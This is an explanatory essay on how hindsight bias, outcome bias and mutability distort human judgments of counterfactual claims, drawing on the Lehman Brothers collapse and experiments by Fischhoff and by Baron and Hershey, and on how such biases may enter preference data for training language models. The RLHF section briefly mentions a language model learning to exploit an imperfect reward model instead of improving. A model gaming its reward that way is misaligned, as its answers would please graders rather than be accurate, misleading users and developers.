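# Hindsight and outcome bias in human judgments of counterfactual claims

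## Counterfactual claims, their graders and three biases

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened if some past event or choice had been different. One example is "If the Federal Reserve had lent Lehman Brothers the cash it needed in September 2008, the bank would have survived." The "if" part, here the loan, is called the antecedent. Historians, courts and hospital inquiries make such claims, and so do AI systems when users ask how a different decision would have turned out. Whoever judges the claim usually knows what did happen and cannot observe the alternative. Psychologists have studied how this knowledge distorts judgment since the 1970s. It makes the known outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand (hindsight bias), and it affects how people rate the decision that came before it (outcome bias). People also find some features of the past, especially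 unusual ones, much easier to imagine being different than others. Because developers train language models partly on human ratings, these distortions could carry over into the models' answers.

### A loan to Lehman Brothers

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. It had lost heavily on real estate, other institutions had stopped lending to it, and it did not have the cash to open for business that day. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued Bear Stearns and AIG with emergency loans that year but made no such loan to Lehman's parent company. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, by the economist Laurence Ball (2016), re-examines the episode using Lehman's financial statements, the Fed's own records, and emails and interviews that two official investigations collected under subpoena. Few business failures are so well documented, yet Ball writes "We will never know" about what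 would have happened to Lehman in the long run if the Fed had lent to it. The bank might have survived independently, been bought by another firm, or wound itself down slowly.

More documents would not help, because archives record only what happened. An archive can hold the balance sheet from August 2008, but not one from a December in which the loan had gone through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, and the record is enough to show it, since somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is about what would have happened if Oswald had never fired, and as far as anyone knows it is false.

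Statisticians describe the same difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. In *Causality*, Imbens and Rubin use the example of a person with a headache who can take an aspirin or not. Each choice has a potential outcome, the state of the headache an hour later, and the effect of the aspirin is the comparison between the two. The person sees only one of them. If they take the aspirin and feel better, the aspirin may have worked, or the headache may have been about to pass anyway.

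P(outcome | what was done) is the probability of the outcome given the action people took, and P(outcome | the alternative) is the probability of the same outcome had they acted otherwise. For Lehman, these are the chance of collapse without a loan and the chance of collapse with one. Lehman received no loan and collapsed, but this single event does not establish the first probability, and there is no observation of the second case. The second probability concerns Lehman itself, with the loan decision changed and its circumstances up to that moment left as they were. It can't simply be equated with the failure rate among banks that did receive loans, because central banks do not choose their borrowers at random.

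### What can make an answer accurate

If nobody can observe the alternative, we need a definition of accuracy that does not depend on observing it. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, treats a counterfactual as a judgment about the consequent (the "then" part) under the supposition of the antecedent (the "if" part), and stresses that such judgments are often uncertain. On this view, the natural answer to a what-if question is a probability, which is accurate to the extent that it agrees with what the causal evidence supports. Other philosophers hold that a counterfactual is simply true or false, depending on what happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which the antecedent holds. The dispute matters less for grading than it may seem to, because someone who believes there is a fact about what would have happened to Lehman with a loan still cannot look it up and still has to say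 how confident to be.

Ball's case is an example of causal evidence, and part of it is arithmetic. At reasonable valuations, Lehman's assets and liabilities were each about $570 billion, but $115 billion of the liabilities were long-term debts that nobody could call in that year. Even if every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged $570 billion. Ball estimates, more realistically, that $88 billion would have kept the firm open for weeks or months, and Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing loan programme for investment banks accepted as collateral. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support*, a later book chapter (Ball, 2018), puts these figures at $84 billion and $114 billion, so the collateral would still have been sufficient.

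The rest of the evidence comes from comparable cases. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley borrowed heavily from the same programme when their own cash ran short after Lehman's failure, and both survived. Lehman's New York brokerage, which did not go into bankruptcy with its parent, kept trading from September 15 to September 18 on Fed loans of $20 billion to $28 billion. Imbens and Rubin insist that a causal effect can be defined for a single unit but learned about only from several, some treated and some not. This requires assuming that the units are alike in the respects that matter, which can be disputed here. *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball by fellow economists at Money and Banking, questions whether Lehman was solvent and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Experts from the country's largest banks had already failed to agree on whether Lehman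 was solvent when they met at the New York Fed on the Friday before the bankruptcy, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

So the quality of an answer depends a good deal on exactly what it claims. On Ball's figures, Lehman would have had a high probability of opening on Monday and trading for some weeks if it had received the loan. The evidence does not permit a narrow estimate of the probability that it would still have been independent two years later, so an answer that confidently gave one would be bad even if it sounded better informed.

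The antecedent needs the same care. "If Lehman had been rescued earlier" could mean an overnight loan on September 14, a purchase by the British bank Barclays (which came close that weekend), or a government vehicle to take over the bad real estate, and each has its own probability of success. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. If she had not gone, she might have joined the army or an artists' colony. A small addition to the antecedent can also reverse a claim. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen.

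A single probability of this sort can never be marked right or wrong. Probabilities for many similar cases can be checked if other people took the alternative and chance, or something close to it, decided who did. A randomised trial of aspirin can't show what one patient's headache would have done without the tablet, but it can show how often headaches like that one go away untreated. If the figure is 60 percent, a person who puts it at 10 is demonstrably wrong. For Lehman there is no trial, only a handful of imperfect comparisons, and most of the counterfactual questions that people care about are closer to the Lehman case.

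### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and mutability

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it to have been more likely, or more foreseeable, than people judge it without that knowledge. An estimate made without knowing the outcome is a foresight judgment. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of becoming president at 60 percent. After Obama wins in November, the voter says the chance in August was at least 80 percent. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect experimentally in 1975, and Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it since then.

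Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels: misremembering one's own earlier estimate, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one personally saw it coming. The second most obviously distorts judgments of counterfactual claims, because an outcome that had to happen would have happened under the alternative too. But hindsight can also make a counterfactual claim seem more plausible. Roese and Vohs report that thinking about a different result tends to weaken the bias when people think of the result alone, and to strengthen it when they also find a satisfying cause. "If she had trained harder, she would have won the match" makes the defeat look more predictable because it explains why she lost. A grader with hindsight bias may therefore reject one what-if claim as hopeless and accept another as obvious.

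Ball describes an episode that looks very like hindsight bias. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman in 2008, has said since the bankruptcy that he knew beforehand it would be a "catastrophe". Ball finds that this does not fit what Bernanke and other officials said shortly before the event. Hindsight bias could explain the discrepancy, but so could a wish to look prescient, and one case is not enough to distinguish the two.

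People can reasonably change their minds after an event, because the outcome can be evidence. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) illustrates this with a deck of cards. A person who draws a red card learns a little about the deck if they don't know how many red cards it holds, but nothing if they know it is an ordinary deck. Similarly, a bank's failure is some evidence that the bank was fragile. The mistake is to judge people as if they had that evidence before the failure, or to give a single outcome much more weight than it deserves.

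Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out when the outcome is irrelevant to the decision's quality. Suppose two friends take the same cheap trip and both decide against travel insurance, for the same reasons and at the same risk. One of them loses a suitcase. If the family calls that friend careless and the other sensible, it is judging them by their luck. Baron and Hershey found this bias in ratings of medical decisions and gambles, but they do not treat every use of an outcome as a bias. An outcome can be a useful clue when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, which is why governments hold inquiries into accidents. It adds nothing once the judge has all the information the decision maker had.

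Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse because both start from knowledge of the outcome. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) distinguishes them using the example of a risky operation in which the patient dies. An observer who now thinks the death was foreseeable shows hindsight bias, and one who thinks less of the surgeon for having operated shows outcome bias. Baron and Hershey had accepted that hindsight bias could contribute to outcome bias, because a decision seems worse if the death seems foreseeable. Blank and colleagues tested this with questionnaires completed by 123 people in Britain and 159 in Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Games. Respondents who thought the Games had gone well also thought better of the decision, made seven years earlier, to award them to London (correlations of 0.46 and 0.36). Respondents who found the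 success foreseeable also rated the decision higher, but this association was separate, and the path from hindsight bias to outcome bias was too small to distinguish from zero. The study is correlational, and people who were fond of London might have given high ratings on every question. Still, it is a reason not to assume that correcting one bias in a grader also removes the other.

Mutability is how readily people imagine a feature of the past as having been different. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard example of a driver who takes an unusual route home, has an accident and thinks "if only I had taken my usual route". A driver hit on the usual route would have escaped that collision just as surely by taking another road, but the thought comes less readily. Regret, blame and "if only" thinking are stronger when harm follows unusual behaviour than when it follows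 routine, a pattern called the exceptionality effect. Kahneman and Miller (1986), who developed the idea in *Norm Theory*, add that an outcome will seem inevitable when no alternative comes readily to mind. Mutability leads to error when a grader treats the ease of imagining a change as evidence that the change would have mattered.

Hindsight bias inflates one of the two probabilities, P(outcome | what was done). Outcome bias can change how people grade the decision without changing either probability. Mutability affects which alternative people consider when they estimate the other probability, P(outcome | the alternative), and how convincing they find that alternative.

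### From graders' choices to a model's answers

A grader is a person or a model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how graders' choices shape a language model. Graders choose between two answers to the same question, and their recorded choices form the preference data. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers graders will prefer. It gives each answer a number r, and under the usual assumption, a grader prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50 percent when the two numbers are equal and about 73 percent when A's is one point higher. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with a high r, with a penalty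 for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this makes preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) reports that Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and that Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022. Some newer methods learn from the same kind of choices without a separate reward model.

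Accuracy enters that formula only to the extent that graders prefer accurate answers. Their random errors will largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most graders share will not, and the reward model cannot distinguish it from quality. Liu and colleagues also warn that a language model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of improving.

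Graders can look up the answers to many questions, such as who the president of South Africa is. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, one model answers that question with Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the grader prefers Ramaphosa. Graders can't look up the answer to a question about Lehman and the loan, so they have to rely on their knowledge of the collapse and their sense of what sounds right. All three biases can affect judgments made this way. It is an inference that they do so here, because no published experiment appears to have measured hindsight bias, outcome bias or the exceptionality effect in people who grade an AI system's counterfactual answers.

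The test for any method of grading answers to counterfactual questions is whether its scores track an answer's accuracy or its fit with what the grader already knows and expects. When the accurate answer is also the expected one, a high score doesn't show which of the two the grader rewarded. Cases where the accurate and expected answers differ are more informative, such as when one answer says flatly that Lehman was doomed and another says that a loan would very probably have kept it going for some weeks, but that its fate after that is an open question.

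## Fischhoff's 1975 experiment: knowing how a war ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an event's ending changes people's sense of how likely that ending was. He wanted a real event whose ending his students would not know, so he used the campaign that British troops in India began in November 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal.

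### Four endings to one war

The students read about 150 words from a history of the period. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the ground suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to the plains, where enemies fled from a determined attack. In the mountains they had trouble even finding the enemy, their men and animals suffered from heat and cold, and only one general avoided the run of minor defeats. The passage left four endings open: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement and a stalemate with one.

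Fischhoff recruited 100 English-speaking students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and randomly assigned them to five groups of 20. One group read the passage alone. The other four groups read it with an extra final sentence that reported one of the endings as fact. Since the British won, three of those four groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four endings based on the passage.

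| Ending | Mean estimate with no ending reported | Mean estimate when told of this ending | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. All the versions together gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In every one, people who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by 10.8 points on average. Only 2.1 percent of those who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent.

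The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The students rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking sample, the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. If graders behave the same way, they may see an answer that dwells on evidence for a different result as padded with irrelevant detail, even when that evidence was important at the time.

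### Answering as if the ending were unknown

Fischhoff's second experiment tested whether people can ignore an outcome they already know. Eighty other students each read all four cases, each with a reported outcome, and tried to answer as if they did not know what had happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who had never seen it. The average gap was 9.2 points, only slightly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

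The Gurkha war, the best-known of the four cases, is the only one where this result did not appear. Students told to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8 percent, against 29.4 percent among those who knew of no ending. Students told to ignore one of the other endings rated two of them slightly lower than the uninformed group did, and only the negotiated stalemate clearly higher, at 21.2 percent against 12.4. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error. The design was also weak because the uninformed students came from the first experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to the two groups being compared.

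In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome overestimated the others' foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 points. Someone who has to decide whether a bank's directors or a general should have seen trouble coming is in a similar position.

A newer study suggests that people can do better than this when the request is clear. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judging with hindsight first put an outcome at 58.9 percent on average. When the researchers then asked the same people for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49.2 percent, a difference about as large as the usual hindsight effect. Some of the effect may therefore depend on which question people think they are answering. Making both judgments in turn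 also draws attention to the difference between them, and a grader who gives a single score has no such prompt.

Many accounts credit the Gurkha experiment to the wrong paper. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias*, for example, attributes it to Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, who published a different study in the same year. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. Fischhoff reports that they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

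The two studies use the two standard designs. The Nixon study used the memory design, in which each person makes a prediction and later tries to recall it. The Gurkha study used the hypothetical design, in which some people learn the outcome, others do not, and the researcher compares their estimates. A grader's situation usually resembles the hypothetical design, since the grader has no earlier prediction to recall.

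### One replication that worked and one that did not

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment as closely as they could with 890 people and found the effect, with an average size of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two group means divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73 percent of those who did not. Similarly, in Fischhoff's first experiment, slightly over 70 percent of the informed students exceeded the uninformed average.

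Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between informed and uninformed judgments. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got d = 0.12, which would put the average informed person above only 55 percent of the uninformed. They report a 95 percent interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which excludes zero and so seems inconsistent with the main result.

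Both teams used the hypothetical design, asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The Brazilian sample was about half the size of the other, but this can't easily explain the failure. If Seda and colleagues had split it into five equal groups, each would have had about 86 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.60 almost every time. The participants and the materials are more likely explanations. A plan for a Brazilian replication specified culturally adapted versions of the original texts in an online questionnaire, and a short account of a remote war may engage some readers much less than others. Seda and colleagues also measured depressive symptoms and found no association with hindsight bias, although earlier work had reported one.

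FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists these two attempts and a third, by Pinto in 2024, which also failed. Counting two failures and one success probably overstates the evidence against Fischhoff's finding, because the two failures may well come from one project. Pinto's study also examined depressive symptoms, and it reports its null result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues.

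*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the literature, describes the bias as present in many experimental and real-world settings, from clinical diagnosis to patent evaluation. Rubin, however, quotes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who asked scientists at poster presentations how expected their results had been and concluded that researchers had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. It is reasonable to expect the bias in many graders, but its size on any particular set of questions would have to be measured.

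### How an ending comes to look likely

Fischhoff favored the explanation that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, without noticing. He also suggested that they reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways events could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. A third possibility was that they start by giving the actual outcome a probability of 100 percent and then lower it too little.

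Later researchers have attributed the three forms of the bias to different mechanisms. Distorted memory comes mainly from new information strengthening memories that agree with it. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Linda Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the story in ways that fitted the ending.

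An outcome seems inevitable mainly because people can explain it, and the better the explanation, the more inevitable it seems. Roese and Vohs draw on Robyn Dawes's argument that people can see many causes and many possible results when they look ahead, but tend to link one result to one cause when they look back. In a later experiment modelled on Fischhoff's, hindsight bias disappeared when the account included a chance event that could have led to either result, which supports the role of explanation.

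How foreseeable an outcome feels depends more on how easy it seems to explain and on what people would like to believe about themselves. In several experiments, participants who had to think of two explanations for what happened showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of ten, because the difficulty of finding ten made the outcome seem less obvious. Similarly, people who struggle to think of ten ways things could have gone differently may conclude that no other outcome was possible. Motives can strengthen or weaken the bias. People who had control over a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders, who include most graders, are more inclined to say that they knew it all along.

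The three forms of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, yet their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened. A researcher who tested only graders' memories could therefore mispredict how they would judge a what-if answer.

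### From hindsight to what-if answers

Fischhoff asked students to judge how likely an ending was, given what people actually did. He did not ask what would have happened if Britain had sent different generals, so applying his results to counterfactual claims requires an inference.

A grader who feels that an outcome was inevitable may favour the answer "it would have happened anyway", but the same grader can also feel that it was foreseeable and be drawn to the conflicting answer "they could have prevented it". Suppose the evidence gives a bank a 50 percent chance of failing without a loan and a 35 percent chance with one. The bank gets no loan and fails, and hindsight raises the grader's first figure to 70 percent. If the second figure stays at 35, the loan will seem to cut the risk of failure by 35 points instead of 15, and the grader will favour an answer that blames the central bank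 for not lending. If the feeling of inevitability also raises the second figure by 20 points, to 55, the grader will think the bank would probably have failed even with the loan. In both cases the grader passes over the accurate answer, which is that a loan would have helped somewhat and the bank would more likely than not have survived with it.

Neither conclusion follows from the fact that the outcome was likely. A loan can make an almost certain failure very unlikely. And people may be able to foresee an outcome, such as a hurricane, without being able to prevent it.

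The wording of an answer could add to the bias. *Counterfactuals, causal attributions and the hindsight bias* (1996), by Neal Roese and James Olson, adds to the evidence that what-if thoughts with a satisfying cause strengthen the bias, and that even a surprising outcome can come to seem inevitable once people have explained it. According to Petrocelli and colleagues (2012), what-if thoughts have this effect because they draw attention to one cause of the outcome. An AI answer such as "if the generals had known mountain warfare, the early defeats would not have happened" supplies such a cause, so it may make the defeats seem more predictable to the grader and the answer itself more convincing. An answer that sets out several possible courses of events might seem weaker because it would give the grader less help in forming a single story.

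This could affect training. Suppose a company launches a product in spring and it fails, and a user asks an AI system how likely the product would have been to fail if the company had waited until autumn. Good evidence from similar launches supports an estimate of 40 percent, and the spring failure adds nothing to that evidence. A grader who didn't know about the failure would also estimate 40 percent, but the actual grader knows about it and estimates 60 percent.

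One answer gives the accurate figure, 40 percent, and another says 60. If the grader's score falls by one point for every 20 percentage points between an answer and the grader's own estimate, the accurate answer scores one point lower. Under the usual formula for preference data, the grader will choose the inaccurate answer about 73 percent of the time. Without hindsight, the grader would have chosen the accurate answer about 73 percent of the time. Even an answer of 75 percent, which is 35 percentage points too high, is closer to the grader's estimate than the accurate answer is. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to give higher scores to overestimates.

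### When the outcome is evidence

The example assumes that nobody learned anything from the failure. In real cases people often do, and the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that they are then right to change their estimates. He considers someone who must judge how strongly somebody's evidence at the time supported a hypothesis H. Hindsight bias, as he defines it, means expecting that support to be stronger after learning that H is true. He gives two reasons why this is often rational.

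People judging a past event rarely have all the evidence that those involved had. A juror told that a train derailed has read a summary of the case, while the railway's employees had years of experience with the track. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment suggests that some of what the employees had seen pointed to danger.

Hedden's second reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because it may be hard to tell what that evidence supports. He imagines someone who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. Under one version, an exposed person has a 99.9 percent chance of cancer, and under the other, 0.1 percent. The analyst can't tell which is right, so settles on 50 percent. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should conclude that the first version was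 almost certainly right and that the data had pointed strongly to cancer all along.

Fischhoff had seen part of this problem. Someone who knew of four wars just like the Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won, could reasonably raise their estimate of a Gurkha victory above 50 percent after hearing that the Gurkhas had won another. More recent experiments on country populations also fit Hedden's view. People who learned the true populations of some countries showed hindsight bias about their earlier guesses, but also made better guesses about other countries.

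Hedden accepts that people can raise their estimates too far after learning that an event happened. How far an estimate should move depends on how unsure the grader is about what probability the evidence supported. If the grader's best guess was m, with variance v around it, Bayes' rule gives a new best guess of m + v/m once the event is known to have happened. A grader who is certain that the evidence supported 40 percent should stay at 40. One who is equally inclined to 20 and 60 percent should move from 40 to 50. A move from 40 to 60 would make sense only for someone equally inclined to about 12 and 68 percent.

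The formula also gives a rough check on Fischhoff's students. The rise from 33.8 to 57.2 percent for a British victory would fit a reader undecided between about 6 and 62 percent, who has very little idea what the passage shows. But the average rise of 10.8 points from an average of 25 percent requires indecision only between about 9 and 41 percent, which is reasonable after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. Hedden's argument could therefore account for a good deal of the average effect in the first experiment, though it explains the largest shifts less easily.

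Results are harder to explain this way when the design has a measurable right answer. In the memory design, that answer is the original prediction, which is on record. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the objection even to memory, arguing that people who are unsure what they thought, and who trust their own judgment, should take an event as a sign that they expected it. This is fair for a single event. But over many varied events, people who used outcomes correctly would make errors in both directions, and their recollections would match their predictions on average. A consistent shift towards what happened means they are giving the outcome too much weight.

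Estimates of what other people thought can be checked in the same way. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues asked one group of people to decide whether each of a set of blurred photographs contained a human. Other participants saw the sharp versions and estimated how many people in the first group had guessed correctly. The researchers compared these estimates with the actual numbers and still found hindsight bias.

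Fischhoff's third experiment allows a similar check if we leave out the false endings, which would mislead even a perfect reasoner. For the four true outcomes, informed students guessed that uninformed ones had given average probabilities of 39.4, 15.0, 44.4 and 36.6 percent. The uninformed students in his first experiment had given 29.4, 11.3, 34.4 and 26.9 percent. All four guesses were too high, three of them by about 10 points, though four cases are not many.

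A researcher can also tell participants the exact odds, as with a draw from an ordinary deck of cards, so that they learn nothing from the result about what they should have expected. In most what-if questions the exact odds are unknown, and the outcome is evidence about them. People's estimates will then be inaccurate if they ignore that evidence or adjust too much for it.

### Looking up the past in sources written afterwards

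A grader who distrusts their own sense of the past may turn to a reference work, but its writers usually knew the outcome too. Psychologists have compared versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after many kinds of events. Most of the articles showed no hindsight bias, which is better than research on individuals would suggest. The exception was articles about disasters, whose later versions made the event look more predictable.

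The same researchers also gave biased articles to readers. The articles produced hindsight bias in people who had never heard of the event and increased the existing bias of people who already knew what had happened.

People are also most likely to ask what could have been done differently after a disaster. An encyclopedia article about a nuclear accident may make the accident look predictable, so a grader who checks an AI answer against it may mark the answer down for saying that the risk seemed small at the time. Consulting several such articles would not necessarily help, because everyone who wrote them knew about the accident.

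## Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiment: judging a doctor by whether the patient lived

Fischhoff's students judged how likely an outcome had been. A grader often also has to judge whether somebody chose well, and a claim such as "the other treatment would have been better" can prompt both judgments at once. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether people think worse of the same medical decision when the patient dies.

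### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In the first, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of people who have the operation die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. The second case is identical except that the man dies. The researchers chose 8 percent because people in a pilot study had found the decision difficult at that rate.

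The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 meant that the two were equally good. The instructions reminded the students to judge the thinking behind the decision. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The students therefore rated the decision about one point lower when he died, but on average they did not judge the operation to be a mistake.

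Seven pairs of cases differed only in the outcome, and the average gap in ratings was 0.70 points. Students rated the success higher in 44 percent of comparisons and the failure higher in 9 percent, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not considered it, yet all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

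### Giving raters everything the doctor knew

Baron and Hershey gave the students the odds and a description of each possible result, so that the students would have no good reason to infer from the outcome what the doctor had known. The outcome was the only thing the students knew that the doctor had not known when making the decision.

Students might still have thought that the doctor knew something about this particular man. Some of the cases tested this by having the patient make the decision himself. The gap was 0.48 points in those cases, compared with 0.80 when a doctor decided. In Experiment 4, the researchers told 29 students that the doctor had no more relevant information than they did, and that other hospital staff carried out the operation. They then used only the ratings of students who agreed that the outcome was irrelevant. These ratings should not have depended on the outcome,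 but the students rated successful decisions slightly higher, by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, and rated the doctors who made them 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale of competence.

Experiment 3 used a choice about money instead of a medical decision. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble. He would learn how the gamble had turned out even if he took the $200. Forty students rated his choice from −30 to 30.

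| His choice | Result of the gamble | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Of the results in the five studies, the last two rows come closest to a counterfactual claim. The man gets $200 in both, but the students rated him higher when the gamble he had turned down would have lost. Across all the gambles in the experiment, the result of the rejected option changed ratings by 5.0 points on average, about half as much as the result of the chosen one (9.9 points). Such a test is hardly possible in medicine, where nobody learns what the other treatment would have done.

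Experiment 5 tested a case in which the better decision had the worse outcome. Baron asked 111 students in his course on thinking and decision making to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card drawn would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other held an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the classmate drew red from the unknown deck, switched to the ordinary one and won again. In another, the classmate drew black, switched and lost again. The loser made the better second choice, because a black card is a reason to abandon an unknown deck and a red card is a reason to stay with it. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

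### A replication with 692 people, and one that failed

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect reliably. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases in a preregistered online study of 692 people, each of whom saw a single version. Decisions that ended well averaged 1.78 on the original scale, and decisions that ended badly averaged 0.68. The effect size was d = 1.10 when the doctor had decided and d = 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are larger than the original ones, but the designs are hard to compare. Participants also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate anything, which may have drawn extra attention to the outcome.

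Unlike the original students, most people in the larger sample said that the outcome should count when Aiyer and colleagues asked them, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 said that it should not. (A sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this.) Those 44 still rated successes higher, by d = 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Some of the others may have thought the question was about weighing possible outcomes in advance, which any good decision requires. But if many graders sincerely believe that a bad result shows a bad choice, the bias is more than a lapse they would correct once they noticed it.

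Aiyer and colleagues also asked two new questions. People held the decision maker more responsible for a success than for a failure (6.01 against 5.51 out of 7). When the operation had succeeded, they were also somewhat more inclined to think most people would have chosen it. An exploratory analysis suggested this belief accounted for roughly 15 percent of the outcome's effect on ratings.

The evidence for outcome bias in ethical judgments is weaker. In 2010 Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported that people judge a decision as less ethical when chance leads to harm, especially if they can identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, did not find the effect in their main preregistered analysis. Bazerman took part in the replication and has since withdrawn support for the 2010 paper. In *Nameless Plus Harmless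 = Blameless*, a Many Co-Authors web page about the origin of the paper's data, he reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The failed replication doesn't count directly against the medical result, because rating how ethical an act was is a different task from rating how well someone weighed the odds. But it does mean that the 2010 paper should not be used as evidence that the bias extends to ethics.

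### Doctors who review other doctors

Outcomes affect the judgments of professionals as well as students. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

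According to Cooper's account of a talk by Cheney, pairs of reviewers who examined the same malpractice files agreed only slightly about temporary injuries and considerably more about permanent ones. They may have agreed more about permanent injuries simply because they shared a tendency to condemn care that ended in lasting harm. Companies that train AI models often check how far their graders agree with one another, and agreement that came from a shared bias like this would look like reliability.

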